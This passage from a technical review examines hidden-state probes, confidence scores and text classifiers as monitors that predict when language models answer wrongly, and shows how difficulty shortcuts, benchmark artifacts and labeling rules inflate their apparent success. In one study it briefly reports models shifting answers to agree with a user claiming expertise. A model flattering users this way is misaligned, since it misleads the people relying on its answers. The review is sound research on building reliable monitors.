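The probe on the whole answer led by 0.11 to 0.16. Some of what it detects may be superficial. Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights, which can't have learned anything about finance, and that probe still had an AUROC of 0.625 on a smaller set of FinQA answers. The real probes were clearly above this score, which is a better reference point than 0.5.

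These figures compare two separate monitors. Wang also reports results for combined monitors, but only across all answers, not for confident answers separately. Adding the probe to the output scores raised the AUROC by 0.09 for Qwen, 0.04 for Llama and 0.07 for Gemma. On TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions, the gain was only 0.01 to 0.02.

A firm that reviewed a fifth of Qwen's answers would catch 45% of the errors if it used the probe to choose which answers to review, and 38% if it used the output scores. For Gemma, the figures are 44% and 38%. For Llama, whose output scores were already fairly informative, both methods catch 38%. The firm would also need to train a new probe for each kind of question, since a probe's AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when it was moved between the two question sets.

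The study's main gap is that no monitor read the model's written reasoning. The probe's advantage was largest for answers that had the wrong sign or that used the right figures but calculated wrongly. For example, a model might copy two years' revenue correctly and then divide by the wrong year's. That mistake is visible in the written reasoning, and another model might catch it by redoing the calculation. On CRV's arithmetic steps, a grading model that read only the text did at least as well as the attribution graphs. Wang has shown that hidden states add to confidence scores on FinQA, but they may add little to a careful reading of the answer.

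### Predicting success from the first 48 tokens

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, included readers of the text. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Given some facts and rules, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin's probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test included only responses that hadn't stated an answer by then.

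Several other monitors used the same stretch of text. Their AUROCs at predicting whether the eventual answer would be right were:

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained to read the text | 0.552 |
| Word and phrase frequencies | 0.641 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained to read the text | 0.770 |

The hidden states appear to add 0.243 over token probabilities alone. But DeBERTa, a language model designed for classifying text, did just as well without them. A probe may therefore detect only signs of failure that another model could find in the response's text. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) investigates this possibility by training probes on other models' hidden states.

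On the original test, DeBERTa's tie with the probe depends on how Kirin labeled the answers. The model often kept writing after it had answered, and the original labels used the last answer it gave. With labels based on the first answer, DeBERTa fell to 0.523, while the probe reached 0.777. Only 45 of the 412 responses in that test were wrong, so changing a few labels can affect the scores. On a larger second set of questions, which used first-answer labels from the start, DeBERTa again did about as well as the probe.

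Kirin used that second set, 1,164 harder questions, to check whether the probe was only recognizing difficult questions. A baseline of token probabilities plus six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it needs, had an AUROC of 0.681. The hidden states alone had 0.683. Adding them to the baseline raised its AUROC to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 (interval −0.006 to 0.109). The gain was 0.153 when the baseline used only token probabilities, so including the question's features removed about two-thirds of it.

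A monitor that can wait for finished answers may not need a probe. Kirin had the model answer each question four times, then combined the number of answers that agreed with their length, their token probabilities and the question's features. Adding the probe to these did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to trust. The probe could still save computation by flagging a response after 48 tokens, though Kirin's attempts to use probes to improve the model's answers didn't clearly succeed.

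To rule out difficulty altogether, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A classifier based on word and phrase frequencies reached 75%, so here too the text was enough. In most pairs, the wrong response stated its answer sooner. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. The model may have been rushing to a conclusion, which seems to have been noticeable in its first few sentences. The result didn't clearly extend to school math problems, where the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, or to an earlier version of the same model, where it ranked 57%.

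## Whether the signal concerns the model's error or the question's difficulty

Some questions are hard for almost every language model. A probe could learn to recognize them from their topic, or from how obscure the people in them are, and so predict failures without detecting anything about how this particular model handles the question. Similarly, a driving monitor can score well just by recognizing turns. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes point to this risk, since they kept predicting how hard people find a math problem even when their predictions of the model's own success got worse.

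The control for this is to predict model A's errors from model B's hidden states. Both models read the same question. Researchers train one probe on A's hidden states and another on B's, and both probes learn from A's right and wrong answers. B's hidden states can reflect anything a capable reader would notice about the question, but not what happened inside A. Ashuach and colleagues call the difference between the two probes the premium gap:

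$$\text{premium gap} = \text{AUROC}(\text{A's own states}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{best other model's states})$$

If the gap is zero, the probe on A gives no evidence of using anything private to A.

### Shortcuts in the question

This control takes less compute if model B is replaced with a small program that has little factual knowledge. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a sentence encoder, a small network that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than Llama 3 8B, so it can capture a question's topic and form but stores few answers. They trained a classifier on the encoder's output to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six sets of factual questions.

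Seo and colleagues describe several shortcuts that make this possible:

- Llama does much better on some topics than on others, so the topic alone is informative.
- The form of the question matters too. In a dataset called Mintaka, Llama got 73% of the yes/no questions right, but only 40% of those that ask for a number.
- Some answer keys are incomplete. ParaRel, another dataset, asks which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics. Questions about people's fields therefore produce many errors that aren't errors, and a probe can learn to expect them.

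To limit the shortcuts, the researchers removed question types that are easy to guess, or trained and tested on different topics. They then compared the encoder with a probe on Llama's hidden states (the paper gives two figures for the encoder on the original HotpotQA):

| AUROC | Encoder, original | Encoder, restricted | Probe, original | Probe, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
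| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 or 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Explain (longer answers) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The probe lost much of its advantage over guessing, especially on ParaRel and Explain, but it stayed ahead of the encoder by 0.07 to 0.18. Seo and colleagues treat this lead as a measure of the model's self-knowledge. That probably overstates it, because the encoder is so small. For example, the encoder may lack information about which people are famous, which any large language model has. Some of the lead could therefore still come from information about the question. The change of topic may also have hurt the probe's performance for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

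A much simpler signal held up better on the restricted questions. The researchers told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens as a confidence score. On the original ParaRel questions, this score reached 0.69, far behind the probe's 0.89. On the restricted versions of ParaRel, Mintaka and HotpotQA, it beat the probe by 0.01 to 0.03. A single confidence score can carry little information about the topic, so it depends less on shortcuts than the probe does.

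### Predictors trained on other models' answers

Another large language model makes a stronger outside observer than a sentence encoder. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. These predictors are whole language models fine-tuned to answer yes or no, not probes on hidden states.

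When the predictors saw only the question, Llama predicted its own success with an accuracy of 77.6%, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The paper features this comparison prominently, but it is almost uninformative. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would do just as well. The AUROCs are more useful:

| Predictor | Sees | Predicting Qwen | Predicting Llama |
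|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Question only | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama | Question only | 0.732 | 0.747 |
| Qwen | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Question and answer | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did every time. Its lead is easy to explain when its input includes the answers, because it has more knowledge of the material and can detect Llama's mistakes. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no private knowledge of their own correctness.

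The question-only results suggest there may be a small signal specific to the model's own errors. The two self-predictions average 0.755 and the two cross-predictions 0.743. In two pairs of smaller models, self-prediction is also ahead, by 0.009 and 0.005. But the paper reports both 0.719 and 0.730 for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself, so differences of this size could easily be chance. When the predictors could see the answers, cross-prediction was ahead by about 0.015, perhaps because a model is more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model is to accept them.

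Xiao and colleagues then trained a general predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the past answers of eight models. It predicted Llama 3.1 8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a predictor trained on that model's answers alone. For Qwen3-8B's correctness, it scored 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version of Qwen3-8B trained only to predict itself. The general predictor had some advantage because it was trained on eight times as many examples as each specialized one, but most of those examples came from other models and still improved its predictions.

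Removing the name of the model that had answered barely changed the general predictor's performance. In a version otherwise given only the question and the chosen option, the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that such comparisons can hide private knowledge. If A and B usually fail on the same questions, B's hidden states may predict A's errors only because they reveal B's own. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions:

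| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 500 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 300 |

Suppose also that B's hidden states reveal exactly whether B will succeed, and nothing else. A monitor that predicts that A will fail whenever B does would catch 300 of A's 400 failures and raise 100 false alarms on A's 600 successes. Its AUROC would be 0.79, even though it uses no information about A. But it would be wrong on all 200 questions where only one model succeeds.

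Ashuach and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three factual datasets and two math datasets. The models agreed on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They trained a probe at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs.

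In math, reading a model's own states gave no advantage over reading another model's states across all questions. On factual questions, it helped only for Gemma. But Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so its advantage may simply come from representing questions better.

The researchers then tested the same probes only on the questions where A and B disagreed. They deliberately did not retrain the probes on these questions, because A is right on them exactly when B is wrong. A retrained probe could predict whether B will succeed and give the opposite prediction for A. In the example above, it would get a perfect score without any information about A.

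Keeping the original probes creates a bias in the other direction. The probe on B has learned to use B's success as evidence that A will succeed, which is misleading on every disagreement. But this can hurt the probe only if B's states contain private information about B. A gap would therefore still be evidence of private information, but its size would exaggerate how much A's own states help.

On factual questions, the gap appeared for all three models on all three datasets, but the self-probes closed only about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect AUROC of 1. When the test added the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside source, the AUROC gains were only 0.015 to 0.034, and two of the nine were no longer statistically significant. Those figures imply that the self-probes' own AUROCs were only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, close to guessing. At the best layer,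 the gains were larger, ranging from 0.030 to 0.081.

In math, the self-probes had no consistent advantage even on the disagreements. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a math problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any model can detect, while each model has its own store of facts. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the self-probes' advantage was near zero in the early layers, appeared between 25% and 40% of the way through the probed layers, roughly where models retrieve facts, and then grew. Another possible reason for the math result is that the probes read only the question, before the model can make a mistake in its calculation.

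This result helps show what hidden states contain, but an operator can't easily use it to build a monitor. Finding the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong requires knowing the right answers, and over all factual questions Llama's and Qwen's own states were no better than another model's.

Much of what the probes detect seems to be how familiar the people and things in a question are. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses...", and probed the hidden states again. On the factual datasets, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing.

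### Recalling something and getting it right

A model can be very familiar with somebody and still get a fact about them wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. They divided the wrong answers into two kinds:

- In an unassociated hallucination, the model makes little use of the person's name. For example, it knows nothing about a certain Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland.
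- In an associated hallucination, the model relies on a strong but misleading link. For example, it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often occur together. He was born in Honolulu.

To tell these apart, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name, so that the rest of the network could no longer draw on it. They then measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

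$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

P and Q are the probabilities before and after the block, and the result is 0 if the block changes nothing. A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if its change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

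An associated hallucination resembles a correct answer internally because the network processes both in much the same way. The early layers collect what the model has learned about the person. Attention in the middle layers carries this to the last token, and the late layers turn it into an answer. When Llama outputs "Chicago", it has retrieved a real connection to Obama that answers a different question. In an unassociated hallucination, little information about the person reaches the last token, so the hidden states for different people stay similar and form a recognizable cluster.

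Some of this similarity follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined associated hallucinations, as errors that rely on attention to the name. They therefore also disrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token. These disruptions again affected correct answers and associated hallucinations similarly.

The difference between the two kinds of error had a large effect on monitors. These are the AUROCs for telling each kind from correct answers on Llama:

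| Signal | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Wikipedia page views, which involve no language model, detected unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probe did. Most of the signal the probe found in these cases could therefore come from how well known the person is. On associated hallucinations, page views and answer probability were no better than guessing.

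The probe's score of 0.69 suggests that hidden states contain a little more information than familiarity alone. But the labels may explain part of this score. The researchers applied their cutoff only to wrong answers, so every associated hallucination depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. A probe could detect that stronger dependence without detecting that the answer is false.

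Associated hallucinations, which are hard to detect, are also more common in answers about the people users are likely to ask about. For the people with the most page views, 14% of Llama's answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so associated hallucinations made up about three in ten errors. For the people with the fewest page views, they made up about one in a hundred. A monitor tested mostly on obscure people would therefore appear to work much better than it would on famous ones.

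Fine-tuning Llama to decline questions had the same problem. It declined 82% of new prompts like those it was trained on when these led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 33% when they led to associated ones.

### Weaknesses that appear during an answer

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) applied the same control to models that answer questions about images. They looked at kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, instead of single questions. Across 27 open models and 11 kinds of task, task difficulty accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy and the model's overall ability for 36%. Most of the remaining 20% came from strengths and weaknesses particular to each model.

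To test whether a signal reveals this last part, they first remove whatever the other models' results could predict. For each kind of task a, let y be the model's accuracy, p the signal and R the other models' average accuracy. They fit two straight lines:

$$y_a=\alpha+\beta R_a+e_a, \qquad p_a=\alpha'+\beta' R_a+d_a$$

The score is the correlation between the residuals e and d. For example, GLM-4.6V-Flash correctly answered 76% of questions about small details in large images, while the other models averaged 66%, so e is positive for that task. A useful signal would also be higher on that task than the other models' results suggest, making d positive too. The score is 0 for a signal that tracks only the difficulty shared by all the models.

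Kim and Moon probed the hidden states of three models just before each model predicted its own accuracy on a kind of task. The probes scored −0.38, −0.24 and +0.22, none reliably above zero. They repeated the test for accuracy under different image conditions, such as blur and low resolution, and the probe on GLM-4.6V-Flash scored +0.44. But probes on the other two models' states predicted GLM's weaknesses nearly as well, at +0.35 and +0.33. The probes had only about 23 kinds of task or 70 image conditions to learn from, so Kim and Moon don't conclude that the information is absent.

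The signal did appear once the models started answering. The researchers had each model answer five questions of each kind and averaged the probabilities it gave to its own replies, without checking whether they were right. This signal averaged a score of +0.26 across 26 open models, and +0.36 when the researchers used all the questions. Other models' probabilities on the same questions scored about zero. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, the signal scored +0.78 and +0.49 with all the questions.

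These are averages for kinds of task, so they don't show that the probability would flag a particular wrong answer. But they fit Seo and colleagues' results, where confidence in a one-word answer held up better than a probe once the shortcuts were removed. In both studies, the model's output probabilities contained the information specific to that model.

### When a difficulty signal is enough

An operator who only wants to know which questions need extra care may not need information private to the model. Kim and Moon tested this by using different signals to predict which kinds of task a model would do worst on, then handing those tasks to a stronger system. On their scale, handing off tasks in random order scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1. The open models' own predictions of their accuracy scored 0.02, and their answer probabilities scored 0.22. The other models' average accuracy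 scored 0.84 and requires no access to the model's internals.

The test assumes that the stronger system always answers correctly, which makes shared difficulty look like a more useful signal than it is. The stronger system is most likely to fail on tasks that are hard for every model. Sending those tasks to a human expert might work better.

Other models' results mislead when a model differs from the rest. Kim and Moon turned on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3.8-27B, which raised its accuracy on visual math from 78% to 90%. Before the change, the other models' average correctly picked which of two kinds of task was harder for Qwen in 85% of pairs, but afterward it did so in only 51%, about the same as guessing. The proprietary models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also remained far more accurate than the others at counting large numbers of objects, so an alarm based on the other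 models' results would raise false alarms about those counts.

Shared difficulty also doesn't help choose between two equally capable models, because it lowers the expected success of both. It can also make errors on familiar subjects look unlikely. A question about Obama's birthplace looks easy by any of these measures, so a monitor based on difficulty would not flag the wrong answer "Chicago".

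## Whether a monitor survives a change of task or test data

Researchers usually train and test a probe on questions from the same collection. An operator then runs it on whatever users send, where the model may fail in ways that weren't in the probe's training data. For example, the model may invent court cases when the probe was trained only on arithmetic errors. The probe may also have learned to detect something that accompanied errors in the training data but doesn't accompany them elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to an image classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may label a cow on sand a camel. Testing the classifier on more pictures from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, because the cows in them also stand on grass.

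### Statements with "not" in them

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a well-known probe by Azaria and Mitchell, which later papers call SAPLMA. It is a small neural network that reads the hidden state at the end of a statement and estimates whether the statement is true. They trained it on Meta's LLaMA 30B with statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested it on a subject it hadn't seen. They then negated the test statements, for example by turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50%. The ranges cover three layers:

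| Accuracy | Scientific facts | Statements about companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after training on the originals and on negated statements about the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored "not" completely would get nearly every negated fact backwards and score about 18%. The real probe scored between that and chance. Even after training on the original facts and hundreds of other negations, it scored only slightly above chance.

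Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that the probe learned some property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed". Better data can rule out some of these properties but probably not all, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is already settled, and most of those are also commonly believed and easy to look up. Later probes handle negation much better, so that weakness can be fixed once researchers know to look for it.

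### Recognizing the task

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a shortcut in RAGTruth, a popular test set. It contains 17,790 responses in which people marked claims that the supplied documents don't support. The models had to answer questions, summarize news stories or describe a business from structured data. Llama 2 7B made unsupported claims in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else therefore does well on the three tasks together:

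| AUROC, Llama 2 7B | All tasks | Business descriptions | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

ReDeEP, a more elaborate method, combines attention to the documents with a measure of how much the MLPs change the model's prediction. Its score on all tasks pooled together is higher than its score on any single task. The driving monitors that recognized turns had the same problem. Hidden states make it easy to recognize the task instead of the failure, since a simple probe on Llama's last layer identified the business prompts perfectly. Pooling doesn't always raise the score this much. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a probe's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.894 over all tasks and 0.859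 when averaged across separate tasks.

Dubanowska and colleagues then moved detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. All five detectors they tried, including the three in the table, scored between 0.48 and 0.55. ReDeEP's tuned settings didn't transfer reliably either. On Dolly, another set of document-based tasks, its AUROC for Llama 3 8B was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

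The move to SQuAD changed the labeling as well as the questions. People had labeled the RAGTruth responses, while a language model labeled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers, so a detector of unsupported claims may have had to detect something slightly different. Another test, between RAGTruth's own tasks, could show only a small drop because scores were already low on the training task. Logistic regression scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it had trained on, because the researchers had chosen its layer for all three tasks together, and 0.45 to 0.56 on a new task.

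### A marking rule that rewards short answers

Bad labels can make a detector look good even when nobody changes the task. Many studies mark answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, in the same order:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Here L is the length of the longest shared sequence of words, and m and n are the lengths of the reference and the answer. Researchers often count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3. The rule can go wrong in both directions:

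| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Marked | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 2/2 = 1.00 | Right | Right |
| Canberra | The capital of Australia is Canberra | 2/7 = 0.29 | Wrong | Right |
| John F. Kennedy | Robert F. Kennedy | 4/6 = 0.67 | Right | Wrong |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions that have one-word reference answers, and gets 60 right. It writes half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones as six-word sentences, and the rest as single words. Length is then unrelated to errors, so a detector that counts words has an AUROC of 0.5. But ROUGE-L accepts only the 30 right answers that are single words. The 70 "errors" consist of 50 sentences and 20 single words. Every sentence is longer than every accepted answer, and the single words tie, so the detector's AUROC becomes

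$$\frac{50 + 0.5 \times 20}{70} \approx 0.86$$

The detector hasn't improved at all.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that real detectors benefit in this way. The study marked the same answers with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o mini, which judged whether they meant the same as the reference. These are the AUROCs for Mistral 7B on questions that people had typed into Google:

| Detector | Marked by ROUGE-L | Marked by GPT-4o mini |
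|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last place to first. eRank and Eigenscore both use hidden states, and their scores on Mistral had correlations of 0.80 and 0.89 with answer length. The paper says perplexity's score fell by 45.9%, but it divides the difference by the new score. The fall is 31% of the old score. The change also depends on the model, since perplexity did slightly better on average for Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o mini's marks.

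Three people checked each of 200 answers to decide which marks to trust. GPT-4o mini's marks matched theirs far more often than ROUGE-L's did. The sample deliberately included many answers that the two methods marked differently, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on typical answers.

Wrong answers tended to be longer, and the way answers were marked doesn't fully explain this. When GPT-4o mini marked the answers and the prompts included examples, the average length of ten sampled answers still predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A monitor could use length, but it might stop working if a developer asked the model to explain its answers more fully.

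### Answers written into the test

The way some benchmarks supply answers gives detectors a shortcut. HaluEval pairs right answers with false ones that ChatGPT wrote, so a detector can learn how ChatGPT phrases falsehoods. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that four of six common benchmarks put such answers into the model's prompt. On HaluEval, a simple comparison of wording had an AUROC of 0.98 without access to a model.

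The DRIFT probe reads how the hidden state changes between four of the upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Part of this drop may be because the model's own mistakes are harder to detect than the ones ChatGPT planted in the supplied answers.

They compared 22 methods on Llama 3.3 70B, including two benchmarks that they describe as free of supplied answers. HaluBench covers questions from several fields:

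| AUROC | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaloScope (hidden states, no labels) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| INSIDE (hidden states of several samples, no labels) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Comparison of wording | 0.77 | |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most published methods that use internal signals perform close to chance once the shortcut is removed, and that only SAPLMA and DRIFT still work. Output probabilities also performed poorly, because the model assigned about the same probability to wrong answers as to right ones.

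The paper's full results are less clear-cut. Two other published probes, HaMI and PRISM, scored 0.87 and 0.80 on HaluBench. One method based on how much hidden states vary between samples reached 0.78 on RAGTruth, although the paper states that nothing exceeded 0.57 on that benchmark. It also says that comparing the wording is no better than chance on both benchmarks, but its table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. If the table is right, wording could account for much of the 0.91.

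The four probes that did well on HaluBench all learned from labeled errors. Methods that used hidden states without such labels scored only 0.31 to 0.68. But probes trained on labels depend on the data those labels come from. In a separate transfer test, DRIFT trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on HaluBench itself and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five benchmarks. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluBench, it scored 0.31, which means it tended to rate right answers as riskier than wrong ones.

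### Changes that probes survive

Monitors seem to detect new kinds of error almost as well as familiar ones if the task stays the same. Yeats and colleagues' tool-call probes often recognized errors they hadn't trained on. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes trained on four types of reasoning error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, whichever type the researchers left out. *PAIR* (2026) ran the same test with four types of error in agents' runs. Leaving one type out of training lowered the AUROC on that type by at most 0.025, and leaving out two lowered it by at most 0.032, though one type had only ten failures to test on. Both studies compare clean text with corrupted versions, so the probes may partly detect a break in the text that a model's own mistakes wouldn't cause.

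Probes lose more performance on new questions of a similar form, but they can remain useful. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) transferred a probe between GSM8K's school problems and the much harder OlympiadBench, and the probe beat every baseline in both directions. *HIVE* (2026) trained a detector on trivia and tested it on two other sets of short questions. Adding hidden states to a text-only detector still raised its AUROC by 0.03 on one set and 0.05 on the other, but detectors trained on the new questions did better. Wang's financial probes also lost some accuracy between question sets without becoming useless.

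Probes transfer less well when the form of the task changes. Attribution graphs transferred poorly between bare arithmetic and word problems. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes on two sets of questions, tested them on a third, and found no robust transfer, probably because the sets differed in answer format and type of error.

A change of model is even worse, because the thousandth number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the thousandth number in another's. In *CHORD* (2026), SAPLMA and two other trained detectors fell to nearly random performance when moved between three models of about 8 billion parameters. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) reports more success moving a different kind of detector between models, but when the questions changed too, that detector did no better on average than the new model's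 own confidence. An operator who switches models will probably need to train a new probe.

### Training on several tasks

A probe may learn a shortcut that works in one dataset but fails in another. Training on several datasets should push it toward features they share. *The Confidence Manifold* tested this on true and false answers that models read but did not write. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. When probes were trained on several datasets and tested on another, AUROC was 0.73 to 0.91 for five instruction-trained models and 0.50 to 0.56 for three old GPT-2 models.

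The paper also found that probes trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. It concludes that the signal is present in both datasets but lies in a different direction in each. However, a classifier that uses only wording scores 0.98 on HaluEval, so the probes trained there may just have learned to recognize ChatGPT's phrasing.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on robots' successes and failures in several tasks, then tests it on tasks it hasn't seen. The detector outperformed the methods it was compared with.

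*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of falsehoods on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A single probe trained on examples from every domain did well on all of them. This shows that one probe can cover many known kinds of falsehood, but it doesn't show that the probe would catch a new kind.

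Researchers disagree about what such failures reveal about the model. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probe weights using cosine similarity and concluded that models have no universal signal of truth. It counts any value below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which is generous, since 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Ordinary cosine similarity also gives equal weight to directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. Ying and colleagues correct for this with the covariance Σ of the test data:

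$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is less surprising given that the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' raw scores on the test data. If one probe works on that data and another ranks the cases in almost the same order, the second must work too. The measure requires a probe already trained on the target task, so an operator can't use it to predict transfer to a task that has no labels.

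### Labels that block a shortcut

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, changed the labels instead of adding datasets. They appended "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether the appended word was accurate. Each answer appears with both words, so its length alone can't predict the label. They trained only on TriviaQA and let the models write their own answers to two other sets of questions:

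| AUROC | HaluEval, new labels | HaluEval, ordinary labels | PopQA, new labels | PopQA, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Probes with the new labels did better in five of six cases, but the labels don't block shortcuts as completely as Bhandari and colleagues claim. If short answers are usually right, a small neural network like their probes can learn that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not have caused the improvement. On PopQA, the models often asked which person a question meant, and the automatic marking counted this as an error.

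### What a fair transfer test requires

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing on a different dataset, comparing with naive rules and linear probes, and checking that a supposed truth signal handles negation. The other studies suggest further requirements:

1. Leave the whole new dataset out of development. Researchers should choose the layer, settings and threshold without it.
2. Train a second monitor on the new task. If that one also scores 0.55, the task is hard to monitor and the test can't show much about transfer.
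3. Compare the monitor with the best one that doesn't use hidden states, including answer length and wording. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) counts a probe as using information in the hidden states only if it wins by at least 0.05 in AUROC, with a confidence interval that excludes zero.
4. Report every task separately.
5. Mark both datasets by the same rule, and have people check a sample of the marks.
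6. Change the topic, the answer format and the model one at a time where possible. Otherwise nobody can tell which change did the damage.
7. Report recall and false alarms at the old threshold. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at 0.7, and on the new task every score is 0.2 higher. Its AUROC is unchanged, but every harmless case that would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7 now sets off an alarm.

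## Turning a score into a warning in time to act

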